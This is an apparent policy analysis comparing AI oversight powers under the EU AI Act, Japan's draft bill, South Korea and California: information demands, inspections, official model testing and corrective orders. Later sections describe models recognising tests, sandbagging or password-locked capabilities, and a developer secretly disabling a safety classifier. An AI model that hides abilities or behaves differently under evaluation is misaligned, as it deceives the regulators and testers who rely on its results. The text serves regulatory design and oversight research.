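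The formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission request to the cement producer HeidelbergCement in a competition case because the Commission's stated reasons were too vague. A developer could make the same argument against a badly drafted request under the AI Act. The Act sets no standard deadline, so officials can allow a few days for a log file and several weeks for a technical analysis.

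The provider or its representative must answer a demand for information. If the provider is a company, the people who can legally act on its behalf must answer. Lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

### What can prompt a request

The Commission can act on what it finds through its own monitoring. Article 89 tasks the AI Office with checking whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they follow any code of practice they have signed.

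The same article gives companies that build AI systems on someone else's model the right to complain about the model's developer. The complaint must set out the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. For example, if a bank builds a chatbot on a rented model and the developer refuses to explain the model's known limits, the bank can complain that the developer has breached its Article 53 duty to inform firms that build on its model. Such customers know a good deal about how models fail in practice, but many will prefer not to complain because they depend on the developer for access and prices.

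A developer's own staff know even more, but Article 89 gives them no right to lodge a complaint. They can use the confidential online whistleblower channel that the AI Office opened in November 2025.

Under Article 90, the scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel can also request information from a developer to support its own work, but only through the Commission. It must justify the request, and the Commission decides whether the information is necessary and proportionate.

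Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the Act's enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable facts about a model. An evasive answer can also lead to a more intrusive step, since the AI Office may test the model itself if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*).

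### Silence, delay and falsehood

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A failure to answer is the easiest of these to prove. The Act has no separate category for late answers, but a provider that misses the deadline has not complied with the request. A full answer two weeks late would presumably reduce the fine, but the provider would still have committed a breach.

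Incomplete answers are harder to detect. Suppose the Commission asks a company for every test of a model's ability to find software flaws. The company has run twelve but sends only the ten with reassuring results. The figures it sends are accurate but give a false picture of the model. A company could also report truthfully that its model failed a hacking test, without mentioning that its engineers gave the model no tools and only one attempt. To spot either problem, officials would need another source, such as an employee or an outside tester.

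During the 2014 merger review of its purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would link its users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that the matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and it fined the company €110 million. The Commission learned of the false answer because Facebook launched a feature that depended on the matching, but an AI developer that understates a dangerous capability may never launch anything that reveals it.

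A company may also be unable to answer a demand for information because it never kept the relevant logs. The EU AI Act's documentation duties make this less likely, and signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to keep important records for ten years. The accounts of the Japanese outline do not mention record-keeping. Without such a duty, a company could truthfully tell Japanese officials that the evidence no longer exists.

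California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in public, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California can therefore penalise a false claim in a press release, which Article 91 does not cover. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. However, the Office has no comparable power to demand documents, so California is much less able to find out that a claim is false.

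### What unpublished evidence can change

Frontier developers already publish long safety reports, but officials could learn more from the unpublished parts. For example, a company's public report might describe how it monitors its models for dangerous behaviour and conclude that the risk of catastrophe is low, while the full version includes cases in which the monitoring missed such behaviour.

The conclusion might still be right, for instance because the models are not yet capable of great harm. But a regulator who saw only the published report would overrate a safeguard that becomes more important as models improve.

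Private evidence does not always make such a difference. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information had mattered to its conclusions. Redactions therefore do not always hide bad news, but readers of a redacted report cannot tell which ones do.

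METR also depends on the companies' consent. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic voluntarily shared an unredacted report and other materials. A company with poor monitoring would have good reason not to invite METR. Voluntary review is therefore least likely to reach the developers who need it most, which is a strong argument for a compulsory power. The Code of Practice partly meets this need, because signatories promise to give the AI Office safety reports on their models with almost no redactions. Article 91 also covers companies that have not signed, and questions that the reports leave open.

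### Japan's proposed power to require reports

The 18 November draft would let the state demand reports from covered companies, which would also have to report grave harm without being asked. Such demands are familiar in Japanese administrative law. An official tells a company which matters to report on, and the company must answer. The bill has not gone to parliament, and the draft does not specify the form of a demand, the deadline or the office that would send it.

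The draft cites some companies' refusal to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16 of the 2025 law as its evidence that the present system falls short. As 日本時事新聞 notes, the draft does not identify the companies or the inquiries.

This evidence is thin because it could mean that a foreign developer refused to discuss its model's hacking ability, or that a small firm ignored a questionnaire about market trends. Only the first would justify a law backed by penalties. The government could publish the number of refusals and the subjects of the inquiries without naming anyone, and parliament should ask it to. Still, the case for a compulsory power does not rest entirely on past refusals, because even if most companies reply to a voluntary inquiry, the fullest answers come from those with little to hide.

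The accounts differ on whether a company would be penalized for ignoring a demand for information. Under the 18 November draft, penalties would be appropriate for companies that do not respond to a demand for a report. Tuoi Tre News and IT之家, describing the 27 November outline, mention penalties only for disobeying orders. If their accounts are complete, a company could ignore a demand without penalty until the government had issued a recommendation and then an order, which might take weeks during an emergency. However, the articles are short and may have left out penalties for ignoring a demand.

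It is also uncertain whether the bill would penalise false reports. Faisal writes that it would but gives no source, and neither of the two news accounts mentions it. The claim is plausible, because Japan's personal information protection law already punishes companies both for refusing to report to the regulator and for reporting falsely. Leaving out such a penalty would also be strange, because a company could then avoid the penalty for not responding by sending a false answer. The draft's wording about companies that do not respond might not cover those that respond falsely. Courts generally read penal provisions narrowly, so the bill would need to mention false answers explicitly.

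### Whether the state may ask before harm occurs

The working group knew from its first meeting that Article 16 applies only after an infringement has happened. 日本時事新聞 reports that the secretariat's 11 November sketch avoided this limit by describing the reports as a way for the state to collect information about risks. The 18 November draft is narrower because it refers to grave harm that has occurred or might occur.

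That wording would let officials ask for information before anyone is hurt. But if the bill makes a threat of grave harm a legal condition for these requests, a company could refuse to answer by claiming that no threat exists. Officials would then have to prove the danger before seeing the evidence. When a model is poorly monitored, that evidence may be entirely inside the company.

Japan need not accept this limit. Its personal information regulator can demand reports to the extent necessary to enforce the law, without showing that a leak has happened or is likely. The same wording in the AI bill would let the government check whether a company had taken its safety measures, much as the Commission can under Article 91. South Korea's AI law restricts such demands more than the EU's does. The science ministry can demand materials only when it finds or suspects a violation, or receives a complaint.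 That is a workable compromise, although it rules out routine checks.

The secretariat left open how the law should treat research, development and the provision of a service, so it is unclear how early officials could demand information about a model. If their power covers only services already offered in Japan, they could ask about a dangerous model only after the public had access to it.

### Trade secrets

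SB Intuitions' concern about handing over trade secrets is legitimate. A frontier developer's training methods would be very valuable to competitors, and a collection of several developers' secrets would attract foreign spies. Details of how a company's safeguards work could also help someone defeat them.

The EU requires companies to disclose confidential information but restricts what officials may do with it. Under Article 78, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A company therefore cannot refuse a valid request merely because the answer is secret, but it can object that officials have asked for too much.

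The Japanese draft accepts that the technology behind advanced models involves many trade secrets, but it offers only to consider running the scheme in a way that respects information needing protection. This is much weaker than Article 78, because administrative practice can change without a vote in parliament. Existing Japanese law provides some protection. Civil servants commit a crime if they leak official secrets, and the freedom of information law exempts business information whose release would harm a company's competitive position. The bill should make sure that equally strict rules bind AISI's evaluators and any outside experts, since they would probably read the most technical answers.

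Officials can also learn what they need from sensitive material without keeping a copy. During a competition investigation in 2020, the president of the EU's General Court ordered that Commission officials view certain sensitive Facebook documents in a virtual data room, with the company's lawyers present, before adding any to the case file. An AI regulator could examine the design of a safeguard in the same way, and would rarely need a copy of the model's weights to check compliance.

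### Duplicate requests

Companies also object that several governments will ask for the same information. The 18 November draft includes a promise to avoid duplicate procedures, which is easier to keep for standard documents, such as a list of safety tests, than for questions about a particular event. For example, if the Japanese government asks how a model entered a hospital's network in Osaka, the developer can't reuse an earlier answer to EU regulators about the model's training data.

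Article 78 already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. Such an agreement with Japan would save companies from giving some of the same information twice. It would also make false answers riskier, because officials could compare what a company had told each government. Developers that ask for a single international system should expect it to allow these comparisons.

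### The right not to incriminate oneself

An authority that can punish a company for not answering questions may force it to help prove the case against itself. The AI Act does not address this directly, but a rule from EU competition law would probably apply. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not force it to admit the infringement. If that rule applies, officials using Article 91 could ask what a test had shown and which managers received the results, but could not make the company admit that it had assessed the risk inadequately.

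The Commission can still get most of what it needs, because the best evidence will usually be in logs, test results and old emails. Individuals have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), an insider dealing case, the Court held that a person may stay silent if the answers could expose them to criminal liability or a punitive sanction. An engineer facing prosecution over a death could rely on that right even if the employer had to produce the engineer's emails.

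Article 38 of Japan's constitution protects people from being compelled to testify against themselves. In a 1972 tax case, the Supreme Court accepted that this protection can extend beyond criminal trials to procedures that in substance serve to gather evidence for a prosecution. But it upheld a penalty for refusing a tax inspection, because the inspection's purpose was to collect the right amount of tax. A demand for information about AI safety would probably pass the same test, provided officials did not use it as a substitute for a criminal investigation. It is less clear how far Article 38 protects companies.

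The conflict is milder under the Japanese outline. Admitting weak safeguards could by itself lead to a penalty in the EU but would not under the outline, so a developer's lawyers have more reason in the EU to dispute each question before answering it.

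## On-site inspection and official testing of models

Inspecting a developer's premises and testing its model are two ways for officials to check its written answers. The European Commission can require deep access to a general-purpose model, but the AI Act's rules on such models don't let it enter the developer's premises. Japan might do the reverse. According to one secondary report, the planned amendment would allow on-site inspections, but no account mentions a power to require access to a model for testing. The bill has not gone to parliament, and the official draft of 18 November lists neither power.

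### What inspections and tests can reveal

Inspection is better than testing for finding out what a company did in the past. Inspectors can learn from logs when engineers switched a safeguard off, and from training records whether a model failed a safety test before release. They can question staff separately and compare their accounts. They can also check how well the company protects its model's weights, and may find lapses that don't appear in a written security policy, such as engineers with access to the weights leaving their screens unlocked.

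A surprise visit also makes evidence harder to destroy. When Commission officials inspected the fragrance maker International Flavors & Fragrances without warning in 2023, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The officials noticed and recovered them, and the Commission fined the company €15.9 million. If the Commission had requested information by letter instead, it might never have learned that the messages existed.

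An inspection reveals little about what a model can do. Someone has to run the model to find out whether it can find flaws in banking software, for example, because nobody can tell that from its several hundred billion weights. The developer's records will contain nothing about a particular danger if the developer never tested for it.

Official tests can fill that gap and show whether a safeguard works at the time of the test. A bad result is easier to trust than a good one, because a model that writes a working cyberattack for testers can clearly do so, while a failed attempt may mean only that the testers lacked the skill or time. Tests also miss much of what an inspection covers, such as whether managers ignored a warning or whether a thief could copy the weights.

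### How the Commission can test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, allows the AI Office to evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For a model with systemic risk, the Office may also investigate dangers at EU level without first sending a written demand. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel, but the article does not require one.

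The AI Office can begin a systemic-risk investigation without waiting weeks for documents, so it can act quickly if, for example, criminals are using a model to attack hospitals. It must still consult the AI Board, which can advise against the evaluation but cannot veto it. Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's advice, so the Office would need a quick way to consult it in an emergency.

The European Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to test models under detailed rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint panel members directly. The developer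 can object to an expert by giving reasons, but has no right to choose the expert.

Next, the Commission requests access to the model. Article 92 allows access through APIs, which customers' software uses to send questions to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the instructions that engineers write to train and run the model. A developer might have argued that the term does not cover the weights, so officials could not have them.

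The implementing regulation makes that argument hard to sustain. It lists access to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to its internal state while it is running, which testers may also modify. Access can extend to everything the developer's employees can reach. With the weights, testers can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what information it can provide. A thief would do roughly the same, so this gives a much better estimate of the damage that theft of the weights could cause.

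The decision requesting access must specify the technical means and a time limit, and it can set minimum speeds. Without a minimum speed, a developer could obstruct the evaluation while technically complying, by providing an interface too slow to use. A test of 50,000 questions takes about three and a half days at ten questions a minute and under an hour at a thousand a minute.

The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train the model to handle those specific questions safely.

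Before it requests access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, as it may before demanding information. A company that refuses access risks a fine. The Commission may use all of these powers before it opens formal proceedings against the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the detailed rules entered into force.

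### Whether the Commission can enter a developer's premises

Article 92 does not allow officials to enter a building, and the neighbouring articles do not appear to either. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the headings of Articles 88 to 94, the Act's enforcement rules for general-purpose models. The headings cover monitoring, alerts, information, evaluations, corrective measures and procedural rights, but not inspections.

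The implementing regulation's reference to hosting infrastructure is the closest thing to a power of entry. Although the Commission might argue otherwise, this probably does not include the data centre, because Article 92 refers to access to the model through technical means, and an implementing regulation cannot expand the law it is based on. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Hoechst* (1989) that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in the private activities of any person or company.

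A developer can still invite officials to test a model on its premises. This may even be the safest arrangement, since nobody has to send a copy of the weights elsewhere. But officials who enter by invitation could not search the premises or make employees answer questions.

It is odd that officials cannot inspect a model's physical security on site, because the security duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act cover the model's hardware. Officials can instead ask for security plans and outside auditors' reports.

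National authorities have stronger powers over AI systems. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products on the market, requires member states to let these authorities make unannounced inspections and enter business premises to obtain evidence. Each state decides whether the authority can act alone or must apply to a court. The authorities can also buy a product under a false name and reverse-engineer it. The AI Act allows them to do these inspections and product checks remotely. Under the Act, they can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

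An authority that inspects the maker of a recruitment program may find that the fault lies in another company's language model, which only the Commission supervises. Under Article 75, the authority can ask the AI Office for the information it needs about the model, and the Office must send what it considers relevant within 30 days.

Article 75 also gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over any AI system built on its provider's own model. ChatGPT is such a system, so on paper the Office could inspect OpenAI's premises to check whether ChatGPT complies with the rules for AI systems, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. It could not inspect them to check compliance with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, because those duties apply to the model.

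Even this limited power raises a practical difficulty, because Regulation 2019/1020 leaves it to national law to decide who authorises an entry, and the Commission has no national law to rely on. The Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have let the Commission define its own enforcement powers and procedures in an implementing act. It would also have made the Commission the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on their provider's own model, and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

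The Omnibus has since become law, but the final wording of Article 75 may differ from the original proposal because member states were still negotiating a compromise text in March 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The proposed change would not have extended inspections to the systemic-risk duties, and the current text of Article 92 shows no amendment. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists the AI Office's market surveillance role among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

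The Commission has long inspected companies under competition law. Its officials can arrive unannounced, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. If a company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over very large online platforms and search engines, and lets it require explanations of their algorithms. Google and Meta run such services, so the Commission can inspect them too, but only to investigate breaches of that Act.

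Officials also cannot use one law as a pretext for enforcing another. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors, before an earlier inspection, about a separate complaint outside its scope. During that inspection, they found documents about the complaint. For example, officials who entered Google's offices to investigate advertising could not search for AI safety records.

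### What Japan has proposed

The evidence for on-site inspections in Japan comes from Faisal, who writes, without giving a source, that officials could inspect companies whose safeguards they found lacking. 日本時事新聞 lists five matters that the 18 November draft would put into law, and inspections are not among them. IT之家 and Tuoi Tre News do not mention inspections either in their accounts of the 27 November outline.

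On-site inspections may still appear in the bill, though they are not a settled part of the plan. The draft uses the standard legal term for official demands for reports, and Japanese laws often put that power and on-site inspection in the same article, as the personal information protection law does. The government had also been considering investigations for some time. 아이뉴스24's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026), a Korean report citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, said on 22 October that officials were considering fines for companies that failed to respond to government investigations.

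If officials could inspect only after finding the safeguards inadequate, as Faisal's wording suggests, they would have to reach that conclusion before collecting the best evidence for it. Requiring only reasonable suspicion would be more useful. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets officials enter premises or demand materials on the basis of a suspected violation or a complaint. However, the government promised to limit such investigations during an initial grace period.

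A larger testing role for AISI is better supported. According to the 18 November draft, AISI already evaluates the safety of models. An earlier Cabinet Office slide on the guidelines under the 2025 law also included plans for AISI to carry out technical evaluations of models. Neither source confirms Faisal's more specific claim that AISI would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

The ruling party's plans for AISI are more ambitious. In December 2025, the Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) proposed that developers worldwide commission AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release. AISI would rely on other public agencies and private organisations at first and build its own testing capacity later. The party took Britain's AI institute as its benchmark and wanted AISI to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers.

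These tests would be voluntary, because developers could choose whether to commission them. Voluntary testing has advantages, since developers may share more with a trusted partner than with a regulator, and AISI could examine a model before anyone in Japan used it. But if a developer refused, AISI could test only the public version, as any customer can, and the company might suspend its account for asking dangerous questions. The bill could solve this by requiring covered companies to give AISI access when the government asks, in terms similar to those of Article 92.

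AISI's engineers would also be useful on an inspection, because ordinary civil servants might not know which logs to ask for. Japanese law already has precedents for this, such as the Electrical Appliance and Material Safety Act, which lets the economy minister have a specialist public agency carry out inspections. AISI is housed in another such agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, so parliament could give AISI's staff the same role without creating a new body.

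### How inspections work in Japan

If the bill includes inspections, they will probably follow the usual Japanese pattern. An official shows an identity card and asks to enter, and can then examine records and question staff. The company commits an offence if it refuses, obstructs the official or answers falsely, but the official cannot force entry. The Japan Fair Trade Commission inspected Amazon's Japanese subsidiary this way in November 2024.

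Penalties for refusing an inspection work well when a company cares more about the penalty and its reputation than about keeping its documents from inspectors. Under Japan's personal information law, the maximum fine for refusal is 500,000 yen, or about $3,100. That fine alone would not persuade a frontier developer to admit inspectors who were likely to find proof that it had hidden a dangerous fault. The penalty would have to outweigh the benefit of hiding the evidence.

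Officials can make such visits without a warrant because of the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling in *Kawasaki Minsho*, the tax case that also dealt with self-incrimination. Prosecutors had charged a member of a traders' association in Kawasaki for refusing to let tax officials inspect his books. He argued that the inspection needed a warrant under Article 35 of the constitution, which protects homes, papers and belongings from searches.

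The Court accepted that Article 35 can apply outside criminal investigations, but held that this inspection did not need a warrant. As with self-incrimination, the Court relied on the inspection's purpose, which was to collect tax rather than evidence for a prosecution. The threat of a penalty put much less pressure on the taxpayer than physical force would have. The state also had a strong public interest in collecting taxes fairly.

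An AI safety inspection would probably pass this constitutional test, partly because the Japanese outline would not make weak safeguards an offence in themselves. Inspections would have been harder to defend constitutionally under an idea the Yomiuri reported in October, to fine companies for neglecting to prevent cyberattacks. If those fines had been criminal, inspectors would have been collecting the evidence prosecutors needed.

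Parliament could go further and allow forced entry with a judge's approval. In 2007 it gave this power to child welfare officials who suspect abuse and have been refused entry by the family. A similar power over AI companies would be defensible in emergencies, such as when a model is attacking hospitals and its developer refuses to respond. There is no indication that the working group has considered this.

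| Regime | Entry to premises | Testing of models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No power | Commission can require access, including to weights and hosting infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | National authorities can inspect unannounced; AI Office has the same powers over systems built on the provider's own model | Authorities can obtain and test products; source code of high-risk systems only if other methods fall short |
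| Japan, 2025 law | No power | Voluntary |
| Japanese outline (no bill in parliament) | Not in the 18 November draft; Faisal reports inspections | Larger role for AISI; no reported power to compel access |
| South Korea | Allowed on suspicion of a violation or after a complaint | No separate power |
| California, SB 53 | No power | No power |

### An example: a safeguard that is not running

Suppose a developer's safety report describes a classifier, a separate program that reads every request and blocks those seeking help with biological weapons. A former employee tells officials that the company has switched the classifier off for its largest business customers because it slowed the answers.

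In the EU, the AI Office could start by demanding the classifier's settings and the number of requests it had blocked for each group of customers. A classifier that reads all traffic will usually block a few harmless requests by mistake, so a group with millions of requests and no blocks would look suspicious. If the answers were vague, the Office could consult the Board, appoint experts and request access to the model. The Office could also skip the written questions and investigate the systemic risk directly, because the fault could help someone make a biological weapon.

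The choice of access would then decide whether the evaluation worked. Through an ordinary account, testers would see the classifier working perfectly, because the company had switched it off only for others. With access to the live system, they could check the settings of many accounts. If the classifier were off for 2% of accounts and the testers chose 100 at random, the probability of finding at least one would be

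1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

If they checked 200, it would rise to about 98%. They could do better still by starting with the largest customers, as the employee's tip suggests.

The weakness of the European procedure is that companies get advance warning. A company that receives a request for access can switch the classifier back on the same day. Testers would then find nothing wrong, and the Office would have to prove the earlier failure from the company's own record of settings changes. The Office could demand that record and fine the company for a false answer, but it could not arrive unannounced and copy it. Its power to inspect AI systems would not help, because the classifier falls under the duty to reduce the model's systemic risk.

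Under Japan's present law, the government could ask the company about the classifier, and AISI could test it if the company agreed. The 18 November draft would also let the government require a report. AISI could also try the public version, but again it might see only the accounts where the classifier works. If Faisal is right about inspections, officials could then visit the company's Japanese office, though perhaps only once they had found the safeguards inadequate. A recommendation would follow, then an order, and a penalty if the company disobeyed the order.

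South Korean officials could visit the company's office in Seoul at once, because the tip would give them grounds for suspicion. California officials could do neither. The attorney general could sue the company for breaking its published safety framework or making a false statement, and would then use ordinary lawsuit procedures to obtain the documents.

The best order is probably to preserve the evidence, then test the model, then ask for explanations. Neither the EU nor Japan has a procedure that clearly allows this. The Commission could come close by demanding the full history of settings in the same letter that announces the evaluation. The history would be due within a day or two, and everything else later.

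### Expertise, cloud computing and the risks of access

Few people can test frontier models well, and most of them work for developers or with them. The EU's rule on experts' contracts over the previous 12 months could therefore exclude many of the best testers. The Commission must take such contracts into account but need not reject everyone who has one. It would be sensible to treat an expert paid by the developer under investigation very differently from one who once signed a confidentiality agreement with a competitor. The Commission can also contract for expertise more generally, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

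Cloud computing limits what an inspector can find in an office. A developer may run its model in rented data centres in several countries, while its office in Paris or Tokyo contains sales staff and laptops. Seizing a laptop would achieve little, but an employee who logs in while inspectors watch can show them logs stored anywhere. An inspection law should therefore cover data that staff can reach from the premises, as well as data stored there. Server location matters less for testing, although the developer may need its cloud company's help to give officials access to the hosting infrastructure.

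Access also creates risks. Weights that a developer keeps on a few closely guarded machines become easier to steal if the developer sends a copy to a regulator. Experts who study how to defeat a safeguard will write down instructions that a terrorist could use. The EU requires experts to keep information confidential and follow security protocols. Before appointing them, the Commission must check that they have such protocols or can use someone else's.

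The Commission's power to disable logging makes it harder to detect an intruder copying the weights through the officials' account. However, the same logs would show the developer what officials are testing. A good compromise would be to keep the logs but store them where the developer can't access them, for example with the Commission or a security firm that both sides trust. This is compatible with the regulation, which allows the Commission to disable logging only to the extent necessary.

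For most purposes, officials can test the model on the developer's machines, using their own questions, and do not need to take a copy of the weights. The case for taking a copy is strongest when they suspect that the developer is interfering with the test.

### Models that behave differently under test

A developer could interfere with official testing by giving officials a safer version of the model than the one its customers use. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions only when they detected a laboratory test. Researchers caught the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI companies have also submitted special versions of models for outside tests, though not necessarily to hide a danger. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a public chatbot ranking, but the version people could download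 was different.

Officials can check whether the model they tested is the one serving customers by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. A short program can turn the file of weights into a string of characters that changes if even one weight changes. If the two fingerprints match, the weights are the same. The classifier and the model's hidden instructions need separate checks because a company can change them without changing the weights. These checks all require access to the hosting infrastructure, so the EU had good reason to list it.

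The model may also detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, so a good result could partly reflect its ability to recognise tests.

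Models can also hide their abilities. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones, and the models largely did so. The researchers also trained models to conceal a capability unless the user supplied a password. These experiments show that a low score on an official test can understate a model's abilities, but they do not show that models hide abilities without being instructed or trained to.

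In Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, the models made the opposite error and treated real systems as part of a simulation. A regulator that announces a test might therefore see either more or less reckless behaviour than customers would.

Testers with access to a model's internal state can partly correct for its ability to recognise tests. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found and suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. Testers could do the same under the EU rules, which let them modify a model's internal state while it runs. AISI would need the developer's consent or a new legal power to do this. Researchers still can't be sure that they have found every such pattern.

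Officials can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, with customers' personal details removed. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test but only 80% of similar requests from customers, either the test or the safeguard is faulty. The Commission could demand such records under Article 91 if it needed them to check compliance. In Japan, the demand for reports in the 18 November draft might be enough if the bill also required companies to keep the records.

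## Recommendations, corrective orders and withdrawal of a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to call on providers of general-purpose models to fix faults or, at the extreme, to take a model off the market. Japan's outline would let the government recommend a fix and then order one, but the bill has not gone to parliament. South Korea's government can already issue orders, but the fine for ignoring them is too small to matter much to a frontier developer.

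### What the Commission can ask for

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission's online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, lists what the Commission may request from a provider where "necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
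- restriction of the model's supply, withdrawal or recall.

Compliance measures are the mildest. They enforce Article 53, which sets duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and Article 54, which requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If a company never published a summary of its training data, the Commission could ask it to publish one within a month, without showing that the model is dangerous.

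Risk-reduction measures require an evaluation under Article 92 that raises a "serious and substantiated concern", but the provider need not have broken any rule. The Act does not define the phrase. "Substantiated" presumably means the Commission needs evidence, such as reproducible test results, while "concern" requires much less than proof that the model has hurt anyone.

The risk must also be systemic. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a copy of the law with definitions inserted, defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. A flaw that lets users of every chatbot built on a model obtain attack code would probably qualify, but a flaw that one bank caused in its own chatbot with bad settings would not.

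The most severe measures have the fewest written conditions. The Commission can request that a model be withdrawn, without an evaluation, if withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. The general EU principle of proportionality partly makes up for this, since the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new users, and recall returns or disables copies already in use. Switching off a model that runs only on its developer's servers does both, so the distinction matters mainly when customers hold their own copies. In a recall, for example, a bank with a licensed copy in its own data centre would have to delete or disable it.

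### The word "request" and the missing Article 55

A Commission request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act is in effect a corrective order, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. But the Commission cannot carry out the requested measure itself. If a developer accepts the fine and keeps the model running, Article 93 gives officials no way to switch it off.

The soft wording could also cause disputes about which letters count as formal requests. An official's suggestion in a meeting should not expose a company to a fine, so a formal request ought to cite Article 93, describe the measure precisely and set a deadline, since the article itself does not set one.

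A more serious problem is that the compliance measures do not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55 but has no clear power to request that it file the report. Risk-reduction measures are poorly suited to a missing report because they require an evaluation of the model.

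The omission of Article 55 may be deliberate. Articles 53 and 54 form one section of the Act and Article 55 the next, so the drafters perhaps meant risk-reduction measures to address systemic risks. That would make sense when a safeguard is weak, but not when a provider has failed to report an incident. The Digital Omnibus did not close the gap. The AI Act Service Desk marks passages that the Omnibus amended, and marks none in Article 93.

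The Commission has ways around this. Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with it, so a company that refuses to file an overdue report arguably breaches that article too, and the Commission could then request compliance. It could also restrict the model until the company complied, although a court might find that excessive for a late report. Most companies will probably not challenge the Commission on this, since they need a working relationship with the AI Office, but a company already in a dispute with it would have good reason to. Legislators could prevent such a challenge by adding one article number to the list.

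### Dialogue and binding commitments

Here too, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue first. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the talks to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A voluntary commitment from the developer could be the quickest remedy. The developer might offer to limit its model's hacking tools to verified security firms within a week, and its engineers would know better than the Commission which limits would work. The Commission would also avoid a long argument about whether its concern was serious and substantiated.

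The Commission may settle for too little. A company may offer only what it had already planned to do, and a safeguard that stops attackers at first may fail a few months later. In competition cases, EU law expressly lets the Commission reopen a settled case if the company breaks its commitments or the facts change materially, but Article 93 of the AI Act has no such clause.

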